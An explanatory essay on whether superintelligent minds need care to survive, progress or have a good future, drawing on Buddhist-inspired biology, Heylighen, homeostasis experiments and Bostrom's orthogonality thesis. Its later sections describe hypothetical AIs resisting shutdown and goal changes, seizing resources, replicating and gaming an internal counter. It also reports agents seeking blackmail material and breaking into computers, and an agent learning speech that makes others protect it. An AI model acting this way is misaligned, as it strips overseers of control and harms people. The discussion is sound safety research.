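# Superintelligence, Care and the Long-Run Future of Intelligence

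## The question and the meanings of care

Philosophers and AI researchers who study the long-run future of intelligence ask what kinds of minds will exist in the far future, what those minds will want, and whether their wants will affect how long intelligence lasts or how good its future is. Humans have the most capable minds known so far, but many researchers expect machines to overtake them, and those machines may not want what people want. Some thinkers hold that intelligence cannot last, or cannot keep growing, unless intelligent beings care about something or about one another. Others hold that ability and competition determine which minds survive, and that caring is optional or even a burden.

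People on both sides use the word "care" for very different things, from a microbe's pursuit of sugar to a parent's love. They also disagree, often without noticing, about what care is supposed to be necessary for. Separating these meanings makes much of the dispute easier to follow.

### Superintelligence and its carriers

A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A large society of machines might qualify even if no single machine in it did, much as the staff of a research institute together know more than any one of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defines superintelligence more strictly as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes this definition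 and adds that superintelligence is still hypothetical and has no agreed technical threshold.

At the end of 2026, AI systems are very strong in some fields but still make basic errors in long projects. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It also reports that two independent groups of specialists in machine-checked proofs declared "full confidence" in the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research, found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9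 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The study attributed most of this acceleration to AI and found that human researchers still control the process.

The physical stuff that a mind runs on is its substrate. Neurons are the substrate of human minds, and chips are the substrate of Claude. Whether the difference matters depends on what intelligence is. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), a joint work of Buddhist scholars, biologists and computer scientists, defines intelligence without reference to substrate, as competence in reaching a goal despite changing circumstances. It gives the example of a man whose wife receives an engineered kidney. She is still his wife, and he has the same duties to her. Suppose surgeons then replace several more organs, part of her brain, and finally all of it, with every function intact. Doctor and colleagues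 find no step at which the material alone could change what he owes her. Someone who believes that conscious experience depends on living tissue would object once the surgeons reach her brain, because she might then behave exactly as before but feel nothing.

Carriers are the beings or systems in which intelligence exists at a given time, whatever their substrate. Today these are humans, other animals and, to a disputed degree, AI systems. Carriers could also be engineered organisms or hybrids of living tissue and machines. Biologists have already made what Doctor and colleagues call hybrots, living brains wired to control artificial bodies, and xenobots, small proto-organisms made of frog skin cells. If intelligence can move between carriers, then its future and the future of humanity are different subjects. Humans could die out while machines went on thinking, or humans could live on as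 a minor presence among far more capable minds. People now argue about this as a practical choice. In December 2026, the commentator thezvi wrote in his newsletter *AI #197* that many people share his opposition to "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI, but still expect very strong pressure towards a handover.

### Three senses of care

In its thinnest sense, care means that some states of the world matter to a system, and it acts to bring them about or keep them. A regulator such as a thermostat is the simplest candidate. If its target is 20 degrees and its sensor reads 17, it switches on the heating until the gap closes. A bacterium does something similar with sugar. It compares the current concentration with that of a moment earlier, keeps swimming if the level is rising, and changes direction sooner if it is falling. Doctor and colleagues call the gap between the current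 state and the optimal one "stress", and they define care as concern for relieving it. On their account, this kind of goal-seeking requires no high-level self-awareness.

It sounds odd to say that a thermostat cares, and the oddness reflects a real difference between a thermostat and a bacterium. The owner chose the 20-degree setting, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room stays cold, whereas a bacterium that finds no sugar dies. A critic could therefore accept that the bacterium has a stake but deny that the thermostat does. The wider debate doesn't depend on exactly where the line falls, as long as it is clear that "care" implies very little when applied to systems this simple. A system can have a stake without kindness, feeling or any idea of itself.

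When most people talk about morality, they use "care" to mean concern for others, which is giving weight to the welfare of others for their own sake. A parent who gets up at night for a sick child wants the child to be well, and would want this even if nobody found out and the child never did anything in return.

The phrase "for their own sake" rests on the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Someone who saves money only to pay for a journey has an instrumental goal, and would stop saving if the journey became free. Concern for others is by definition a final goal. A dairy farmer may look after his cows with great skill for the sake of their milk, and this can look just like affection until the cows stop giving milk. Similarly, an AI that depended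 on people to run its power stations would have reason to treat them well whatever its final goals were, so its good behaviour in that period would be weak evidence of concern.

Doctor and colleagues describe a path from having a stake to concern for others. An agent's sensors at first measure only its own states, then come to measure the states of others too, and the agent begins trying to reduce their stress as well as its own. Sensing another creature's condition amounts to concern only when the agent also has the goal of relieving that creature. A wolf, for example, can tell very accurately how exhausted an elk is, but it uses that information to catch and eat it.

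Felt care is concern for someone else's welfare that the carer consciously experiences. A friend who sits at a hospital bedside is afraid for the patient and relieved when the fever drops. One can imagine a machine that makes the same visits, says the same words and gives up the same evenings without experiencing anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine is possible, and they have no agreed test that would tell it apart from the friend. An animal that feels its own hunger is conscious and has a stake in what happens to it, but its hunger is not felt care because it is not about anyone else's welfare.

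### Survival, progress and worth

The claim that the future needs caring minds also leaves open what the future needs them for.

Caring about the long-run future of intelligence could mean caring about its survival, its progress or its worth. Survival means that intelligence continues to exist in some carrier, so human extinction would not by itself end it. Progress means that knowledge and abilities continue to grow. It differs from growth in size, because machines that spread from star to star and built the same machine at every stop would expand without learning anything. It also differs from survival, because a civilisation could last a million years on the knowledge it already had. Worth means that the future of intelligence is good. Questions about survival and progress are questions of fact, even where nobody can yet answer them, and models or biological evidence can bear on them directly.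 Questions about worth also require a value judgement, so two people could agree on every event of the next billion years and still disagree about whether those events were good.

With three senses of care and three things to need it for, "caring minds are needed" becomes nine claims.

| | Survival | Progress | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Having a stake** | Intelligence dies out unless its carriers have goals that matter to them. | Knowledge stops growing unless its carriers have goals that matter to them. | A future is not good unless something matters to the minds in it. |
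| **Concern for others** | Intelligence dies out unless its carriers give weight to the welfare of others. | Knowledge stops growing unless its carriers give weight to the welfare of others. | A future is not good unless the minds in it give weight to the welfare of others. |
| **Felt care** | Intelligence dies out unless its carriers consciously feel concern. | Knowledge stops growing unless its carriers consciously feel concern. | A future is not good unless the minds in it consciously feel concern. |

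A few of these claims follow from others. Felt care is a kind of concern for others, and concern for others is a kind of stake, so if survival requires felt care, it also requires concern and a stake. An intelligence that has died out makes no progress, so lasting progress requires whatever survival requires. The same inference holds for worth only if a short future cannot be good, and someone might well think that ten thousand happy years followed by extinction would be good. The reverse inferences are invalid, though people who argue about care often make them.

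According to one argument, a mind must have a stake in order to progress, because an inquirer has to choose one question over another and return to it after failures, and a system to which nothing mattered would have no reason to do either. Even if this is right, it does not support the claim that a mind must be kind. A mind that wanted above all to list prime numbers would meet the requirement, and so would one that studied human anatomy in order to design better weapons. The argument also does not support any claim about survival, because an intelligence might last a very long time without learning anything new. Moving from "a mind must have a stake in order to progress" to "a mind must be kind in order to survive" changes both the sense of care and the purpose it serves, and each change needs a separate argument.

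How long a mind lasts and how much it discovers depend on what it does, so an unfeeling mind that could do everything a feeling one does would last as long and discover as much. Anyone who claims that survival or progress requires felt care must therefore hold that conscious experience makes possible some behaviour that nothing unfelt could produce. The claim that worth requires felt care does not need that premise. Many people think that a universe of efficient machines with no experience would be worthless, however long it lasted and however much the machines knew, even if they performed as well as feeling minds.

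The claim that concern for others is needed for survival means that no intelligence could last without such concern. A single long-lived civilisation of indifferent minds would disprove it. Evidence that cooperative groups tend to do better supports only the weaker claim that concern helps. The stronger claim also does not specify whether every carrier of intelligence must care, or most of them, or only those that set the direction for the rest. One mind can do work that serves another's aims. For example, machines with no concern of their own could run hospitals on behalf of people who do care about others.

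### Selection and singletons

Much of the argument about whether care lasts depends on selection, the process by which variants that last or spread better come to make up more of a population. It happens wherever variants pass on their traits and some leave more copies than others, so it can act on companies and computer programs as well as on animals. Small differences are enough. Suppose 1 mind in 100 belongs to a variant whose numbers grow 1 per cent faster each generation than the rest. If the advantage holds, the variant makes up half the population after about 460 generations and 99 per cent after about 920. No one has to intend this outcome, and the variant need not be better in any other respect.

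A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it, so there is no selection among rivals at that level. It could be a world government with real control, one dominant AI system, or an alliance of states that could enforce its agreements everywhere. It may be democratic or tyrannical, kind or cruel. Firms and individuals inside a singleton may go on competing, but only as far as it allows, so it could in principle protect traits, good or bad, that open competition would wear away.

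### Five positions

Most contributors to the debate hold one or more of five positions.

- **Care is part of intelligence.** How intelligent an agent is depends on how much it can care about, and Doctor and colleagues picture this range as a "cognitive light cone", the boundary in space and time of the largest goals the agent can pursue.
- **A superintelligence can have any goal.** Nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal, a claim that goes by the name of the orthogonality thesis.
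- **Competition produces caring minds.** Minds that cooperate and look after one another outlast minds that do not, so selection favours concern for others.
- **Competition removes care.** Concern for others uses up resources and rules out some winning moves, so selection favours minds that do without it.
- **Intelligence should continue whoever carries it.** It is acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humans as the main carriers of intelligence, a view with the name successionism.

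Some of these views are compatible. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and selection is about which minds become common, so a person can accept the thesis and also expect competition to make either caring or uncaring minds predominant. Someone who expects competition to remove care may consider that a catastrophe and want a singleton to prevent it. Successionism is a judgement about worth, and its supporters disagree about whether the successors would have to care about anything, or feel anything, for the replacement to be good.

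## The view that care is part of intelligence

Researchers usually judge intelligence by how well a system solves problems and treat what the system wants as a separate matter. Some biologists, roboticists and systems theorists reject this separation. They point out that every animal's ability to solve problems evolved to serve its needs, and that a system that needed and wanted nothing would have no problems to solve. Some also make the stronger claim that a mind will care about more and more as it becomes more intelligent, until it cares about other beings.

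### Stress, care and intelligence

Doctor and colleagues define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify stress and find relief. On their account, a problem exists only where something falls short of what would be best for the system, so anything that solves problems must already care in a minimal sense.

Stress of this kind can occur without worry. A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one, and the growth stops once the leg is complete. The missing leg is a gap between the current body and the normal one, and regrowth closes it. Doctor and colleagues regard such repair as goal-seeking by groups of cells, and note that living things solved problems of chemistry and body shape long before any animal had a brain. They also consider "stress" a good translation of *duḥkha*, the Sanskrit term that English writers on Buddhism usually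 translate as "suffering".

The loss function in machine learning is roughly equivalent to stress. It measures how far a program's output is from the right answer, and training adjusts the program to reduce it. If that counts as relieving stress, a program that identifies cats in photographs already cares a little, and saying that intelligence requires care means only that a problem-solver must have some goal, which few people would dispute. The controversial part of the theory is its account of how care grows.

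### The cognitive light cone

Doctor and colleagues compare how much different systems care about by drawing each one's cognitive light cone, the boundary of its largest goals. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks the events that light from a given place and time could reach. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar immediately around it, over the few moments that it can remember or predict. A dog has a larger area of concern, but Doctor and colleagues doubt that any dog can care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can have goals that reach beyond their own deaths, as when someone plants an oak for future grandchildren.

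A system's goals can extend to things it can't change, and can leave out things it can, so a separate "physical light cone" covers the states it could actually reach. A person can hope that a civilisation in another galaxy is thriving, though nothing she does will affect it. A chess player may have a winning sequence of legal moves available but never aim for it, because she can't see that far ahead. The win is then inside her physical cone but outside her care cone.

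Doctor and colleagues' most detailed example of a growing cone is the way single cells form bodies. They describe a lone cell as striving to become two cells. Many cells in animal bodies are connected by gap junctions, small channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. If an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours, which can't distinguish it from their own and respond as if they had been injured. A cell that harmed its neighbour would suffer the effects within seconds, so cooperation has a huge advantage. In Doctor and colleagues' view, each cell is still as selfish as before, but the self it looks after now covers the whole group. The group can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers. Doctor and colleagues describe cancer as what may happen when cells lose too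 many of these connections and go back to multiplying as single cells do, treating the rest of the body as their surroundings.

The cells are good evidence that concern can widen when one being's injury directly becomes another's, but much weaker evidence that intelligence widens concern. The channels between the cells cause most of the widening, and two people have no such channels.

### The bodhisattva's vow

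In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva is a being who has vowed to reach complete awakening, which includes knowledge of all things, in order to help every sentient being throughout space and time. Doctor and colleagues argue that taking this vow doesn't change a person's physical light cone, because her body and skills stay the same. But it makes her care cone infinite, because her goals now concern every being that will ever live. They measure intelligence by the scale of a system's goals, so they conclude that a commitment to unlimited care makes unlimited intelligence possible.

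Doctor and colleagues describe a loop. A mind that cares about more beings finds more problems, it has to become more intelligent to solve them, and its greater intelligence reveals problems it had missed. The loop has no natural end, yet the tradition asks people to take the vow joyfully. An ordinary AI system has a fixed target, such as winning at chess, and once it hits the target reliably, nothing drives it to improve further. A system with a bodhisattva's commitment would aim to enlarge its own goals, and it would always find more stress to relieve. For this reason, Doctor and colleagues treat the vow as a design principle for engineers. They propose building on a foundation of systems that signal their stress to one another, so that one system's unmet need prompts another to act.

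They report no experiment, and the step from large goals to high intelligence is doubtful. They expect a person who takes the vow to go on thinking much as before. Her goals have gone from finite to infinite, but she can't solve harder equations than she could before the vow. The change looks more like ambition than intelligence. Ambition may well lead to ability later, by giving her reasons to learn, and that is probably the most the argument supports.

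"Biology, Buddhism, and AI" also compares the bodhisattva with a mind that vows only to know everything. It suggests that such a mind would tend to become passive, because the wish to know things includes no drive to change them. But a mind that wanted to know what dark matter is would have to build detectors, find energy to run them and perhaps travel a long way to place them, so it could end up changing a good deal of the world.

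### Values that come from staying alive

A second argument for tying intelligence to care begins with survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that values exist because living systems have to maintain themselves. Values here are systematic preferences of any kind, and only a small part of them are moral. A thirsty animal walks a long way to find water and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. The difference is that an organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis or self-production, and dies if it stops. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, whether or not it can think about them. Even the membrane of a single cell distinguishes between them by letting food in and keeping poisons out.

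Natural selection is a harsh way to learn which conditions are bad, because an animal killed by a poisonous berry can't do better next time. Animals that dislike bitter tastes avoid many poisons, so they leave more descendants. Those descendants reject bitter food and survive, so taste does the selecting that death would otherwise have done. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term he takes from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. They come in layers. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal with more foresight sees the thorn bush, imagines the pain and walks around it. Humans add beliefs, reasoning and social norms.

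Vicarious selectors make mistakes. A preference for sweet fruit, for example, can lead an animal to eat a poisonous one. Evolution has therefore added more selectors, but Heylighen stresses that they never add up to a single score. Hunger, fear and curiosity favor different actions, and an animal approaching something can flee when it hears a twig crack. He thinks this inconsistency makes animals robust, because each preference stops the others from going to extremes.

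### The frame problem

Heylighen then argues that any intelligence, living or artificial, needs something like these selectors. Without them it would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. Chess has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so checking every sequence would mean examining 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10^2000 possible 500-word answers to compare. Checking every option is even less feasible in the real world, which has no fixed list of moves.

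An intelligent mind must ignore almost everything from the start and attend to what is relevant, which depends on what matters to it. A hungry animal looking at a meadow notices the berries and the wolf but ignores most of the grass. Heylighen concludes that intelligence and values are not separable in the way the orthogonality thesis requires. He also thinks the frame problem rules out the familiar scenario in which a machine with one overriding goal sets out to remove every obstacle to it. The machine would have to list endless obstacles, such as people, earthquakes, rust, termites and sunspots, plan for each, and then check how the plans interfere with one another.

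Heylighen's own example of chess is a problem for this argument. Chess programs are designed only to win, and they beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They do this by estimating how promising a position is, and they can learn these estimates from experience. The estimates are values in his broad sense, but they all serve one goal and include no regard for the opponent. A paperclip maker could similarly acquire thousands of preferences about ores, power supplies and rivals, keeping each one because it led to more paperclips. The frame problem gives a good reason to think that a capable mind needs a built-in sense of what is relevant, but it doesn't settle what that mind ultimately wants.

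Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world. Rules of thumb from one kind of problem often fail in another, and he expects a mind that cares about only one thing to stay stuck in a small niche. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how far learning can go, and the impossibility of an exhaustive search doesn't prove it. Sailors crossed oceans without being able to list every obstacle. They prepared for the most likely problems and dealt with others as they arose, and a machine could pursue power or resources in the same rough way.

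### Human values without human drives

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid an exhaustive search by learning which words plausibly follow which. They learn this from billions of texts by people, and then from people's reactions to their answers. Because people's writing reflects their values, Heylighen argues, the models absorb those values together with facts. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong". If a user asked it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it might invent new materials, but it would never propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

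Heylighen holds that these are acquired preferences, and that the models have no drives of their own. A language model doesn't produce its own parts or look for electricity, and if the power fails, data centre staff have to restore it. Its goals come from its users. Evolution made animals compete for food and rank, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, so he sees no reason for the systems to want power over anyone. He worries more that they will flatter their users and encourage unhealthy beliefs. He also infers that they have no feelings, since nothing that happens in a conversation can threaten or support their existence.

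The part of this argument about absorbed values is weaker than the part about drives. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but libraries contain plenty of thrillers and histories of conquest, and a model that predicts those well has learned how ruthless people reason. He also describes a case that fits badly with his paperclip example. A user is about to lose his job, and an AI system tries to help by looking for material to blackmail his boss with. The system is taking a harmful step towards a goal set by a well-meaning user. Heylighen proposes training models to refuse such steps, which implies that absorbed values are not always enough. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers.

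Heylighen allows one exception to his claim about drives. If AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection would favour whichever agents copied themselves best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Such agents might come to value their own growth and compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against letting AI agents replicate. On his account, a machine whose values were rooted in its own survival would be more dangerous than one whose values came only from people.

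### Machines with something at risk

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes giving machines an overarching goal of self-preservation, which Heylighen is glad they lack. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals. Their model is homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. Drawing on soft robotics, the construction of robots from flexible materials, they suggest that a machine that had to regulate its own condition might acquire an equivalent of feelings. They also predict that it would work better across a range of environments.

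Three years later, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the prediction about performance with a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network was vulnerable to the digits it read. Those from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, the size of the change it makes after each example, and those from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals the network predicted the effect of the digit in front of it, simulated how accurate it would be on recent images with and without that effect, and accepted or rejected the digit accordingly. The experimenters also swapped labels during training, so that every image of a zero might suddenly count as a nine. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network did little better than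 guessing, while the vulnerable one kept learning.

It is unclear how much of this advantage came from vulnerability. In effect, the network tried two learning rates on recent images and kept the better one, and a program with nothing at stake could do the same. Man and colleagues compared it with networks whose learning rates stayed constant or changed at random, but not with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically. They also used only two sets of simple images. The experiment shows that a network can cope with rapid change by regulating itself, but it doesn't show that minds need a stake to be flexible.

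Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that having a stake can lead to concern for others. An agent that can die and knows little about the future does well to keep as many options open as possible. Other agents can greatly increase those options by sharing information and resources, so the agent benefits from keeping them alive and capable. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues offer this as a theory for others to test, and much of the concern it describes is instrumental. They expect cooperation where agents depend on one another enough, but a superintelligence that could build its own helpers might not depend on humans at all.

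Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simpler version of the question in a simulation inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. Each is either full or hungry, and a full agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it eats. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner. It learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", a number that is about 0.05 when it is full and 3.0 when it is hungry.

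A Possessor that cares only about its own drive should always eat, because passing food gains it nothing and risks hunger. Letting it see the Partner's hunger made no difference. It learned to share only when the experimenters added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

When the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, passing food lowers their combined drive by about 1.5. The risk that the Possessor will become hungry itself adds about 0.3 on average. If only the next step counts, sharing is worthwhile when the Possessor puts any weight above 0.1 on the Partner's drive, but never when that weight is zero, however well the Possessor understands the Partner's condition.

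The same pattern appeared when the agents moved around and when they had to judge each other's needs from outward signs, similar to facial expressions. In one of these tests, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only inferred the Partner's state, and about 2,800 when it also shared the Partner's drive. The Possessor learned to read the signs by studying its own, which worked because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. A machine with a very different body from ours couldn't learn to read us this way.

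These results count against the idea that a stake, or a stake plus understanding, automatically produces concern. The experimenters had to add concern as a number in an equation, which joined the agents' interests much as gap junctions join those of neighbouring cells. The experiment does not rule out Christov-Moore and colleagues' theory, because it rewarded the Possessor for relieving need and not for living longer. An agent that planned for a long life might learn to keep alive a partner it needed, though it would do so for its own sake.

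More recent work suggests that a mortal agent, with its own survival at stake, may also learn how to get others to care for it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, surveyed AI systems for three features: a body that carries the effects of past events, exchanges in language that change both sides, and a continued existence that the system can lose. They judged that ordinary chatbots without memory have none of these, but that six experimental systems have all three. In one, four language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently if they reach zero, unless they negotiate for more. Chen and Chen then built an agent with a simulated body that can wear out. The agent learned which ways of speaking made a partner more willing to protect it, and it chose its words according to how they would affect its remaining life.

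### Enormous goals without compassion

A mind that aims to fill the galaxy with paperclips is a harder test for the theory of Doctor and colleagues. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the project would take tens of thousands of years even for machines that travelled at nearly the speed of light. If how much a mind cares depends on how far its goals extend in space and time, this mind cares far more than any human engineer or doctor does, even though it gives no weight to anyone's welfare.

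The light cone shows how far a mind's goals extend, but not whose welfare counts in them. A nurse who thinks only about the six patients on her ward has goals of small scope but great concern for others, while the paperclip maker has goals of enormous scope and no such concern. Doctor and colleagues use the word "care" for both scope and concern, so their claim that intelligence grows with care can sound like a claim about kindness even where it is only about scope.

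They reply by comparing the bodhisattva with someone who vows to subjugate everyone in space and time for his own pleasure. They argue that his goal is smaller than it looks, because one person's wishes are limited and predictable, and it is easy to picture the state in which he would have everything he wanted. The bodhisattva, however, has to learn what each of countless beings needs and find a way to provide it. The same reasoning applies to a mind that wants only paperclips. It has one kind of thing to count, and its work is done once it has used up the available metal, whereas a mind that helps others to flourish keeps meeting needs that it has never seen before. Concern for others would then be the richest source of new problems and would give a mind the most reason to keep growing.

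This is a serious argument about progress, but it is about the variety of goals, while the light cone measures their extent. Even a very monotonous goal can require varied abilities. To fill the galaxy with paperclips, a mind would have to master physics, mining and space travel, and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. It might eventually run out of interesting problems, but that would not help the people it had already outwitted.

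Variety doesn't guarantee kindness either. Doctor and colleagues consider Māra, a figure of evil in Buddhist scripture who aims to prevent every being from awakening. Māra attends to others just as the bodhisattva does, so they can't dismiss his goal as self-centred. They reply that he only wants to keep things as they are, and that this takes less intelligence than endless transformation. But a more inventive Māra could study each being in order to devise new torments for it. His work would never end, and he would need to know everything the bodhisattva knows about the hopes and fears of others, but he would use that knowledge to harm them.

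The teaching that the self is an illusion doesn't rule out minds like the paperclip maker. Someone who sees her own self as a construction has no special reason to favour it, and the tradition holds that she will then care for all beings equally. This might remove selfishness, but the paperclip maker isn't selfish. It would take itself apart if that yielded more paperclips. Treating all beings equally also leaves open how much weight they receive, since a mind that gave no weight to anyone would still be treating them equally.

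Doctor and colleagues could insist on defining intelligence as the ability to relieve stress, so that a mind that spreads misery has little of it. People who fear a cruel superintelligence would then need a different word for what they fear, but they would have just as much reason to fear it. The theory is more convincing as advice about what to build. Doctor and colleagues urge engineers to create only beings with a large capacity for compassion towards others, and nobody would need that advice if great intelligence always brought compassion.

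## The view that a superintelligence can have any goal

Many philosophers and AI researchers doubt that intelligence makes a mind care about anything in particular. They think a superintelligence could devote itself to curing diseases, or just as well to counting grains of sand. They usually add that a mind with almost any goal would protect itself, learn and gather resources, because these would help it reach the goal. If they are right on both points, a mind could survive longer and learn more than humanity without caring about anyone's welfare.

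### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a mind could combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal. This is called the orthogonality thesis because "orthogonal" means "at right angles", and Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. This skill can serve any end. The same chemistry, for example, is equally useful to a poisoner deciding how much to put in the soup and to a doctor trying to save the victim.

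The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who learns that her house is on fire runs outside only because she also wants to live. If Hume was right, no amount of learning could by itself give a mind a new final goal. Bostrom thinks this supports his view that a superintelligence can have any goal, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be very intelligent without forming such beliefs.

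Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, so he would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a brilliant planner, and that people who want to know what a powerful machine will do should worry about its planning.

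Bostrom suspects that a superintelligence with a goal alien to us seems absurd mainly because every highly intelligent being we have met is human. Compared with the full range of possible minds, those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are very similar. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a mind whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. This is less obvious now that language models learn from human writing. Heylighen rejects entirely the idea that intelligence and values are separate.

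### The paperclip maker

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

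Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, because those means make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Money, for example, is useful for both buying a house and funding a revolution.

His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It would protect itself because a switched-off machine makes no paperclips, even though it doesn't fear death or dislike people. Suppose it makes a million paperclips a year and expects to run for a thousand years. A shutdown tomorrow would then mean about a billion fewer paperclips. If it spends an hour on its own security instead of production, it makes about 114 fewer. But if that hour lowers the chance of a shutdown tomorrow by only one in a million,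 it saves 1,000 paperclips on average.

A superintelligence's survival matters only as a means to its goal. If it could start a copy of itself on better hardware, it could scrap the old machine. Bostrom therefore thinks that for software, keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than keeping the same body.

Now suppose its engineers offer to rewrite its goal so that it makes staples instead. It judges the offer by its current goal, and making staples would mean fewer paperclips, so it refuses. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the chess robot resisting a new interest in checkers for the same reason. There are exceptions. A machine that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its rivals see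 it, to deter attacks. An agent that wants to keep its goal may also fail to do so, especially over millions of years.

The machine would want matter and energy because it needs both to make paperclips. Once it could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from the material they find, it would need only one successful launch to begin colonising much of the observable universe. Giving less weight to the distant future wouldn't stop it, because it would discount the resources needed for another probe in the future at the same rate as the future gain. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend that planet or to calculate better plans for it.

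A superintelligence with a modest goal could still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check again, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values. People would have good reason to fear it, because it might harm them to prevent them from stopping it or to use the atoms in their bodies.

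The machine would also do science, because knowledge improves decisions. Suppose a mission to an asteroid uses material worth 60 million paperclips. The asteroid has a 50 per cent chance of containing enough metal for 100 million paperclips, and otherwise contains none. Launching without further information would lose 10 million paperclips on average, so the machine would not launch. If a telescope could first show whether the metal was there, the machine would launch only when it was. It would then gain 40 million paperclips half the time, an average gain of 20 million. Even with no curiosity about asteroids, it would therefore be willing to use up to 20 million paperclips' worth of material on the telescope.

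This motive for learning ends when further knowledge would no longer change any decision. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a paperclip maker that had perfected its factories might melt down its laboratories to make more paperclips.

Improving its own mind would be especially risky for the machine, because a small mistake could change its goal and lead it to work against its present one. Omohundro expects machines to study themselves carefully and then improve themselves anyway, while Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that they won't want to. A badly specified goal could also lead the machine to stop making paperclips. If it wants a high number on its internal paperclip counter rather than the paperclips themselves, it can raise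 the number directly.

### A good future needs the right goal

If this account is correct, any goal is enough to give a superintelligence reason to survive and make progress. The paperclip maker would protect itself, cross galaxies and learn physics in order to make more paperclips. It might treat people well while it depended on them, but Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more paperclips by destroying them. A superintelligence that wanted everyone to flourish would have equally good reasons to protect itself, gather resources and study. Whether either mind's long future is worth having depends entirely on its goal.

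In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a goal that leaves out a single component of human values could make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it might feel that it had helped a friend when it had no friends. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

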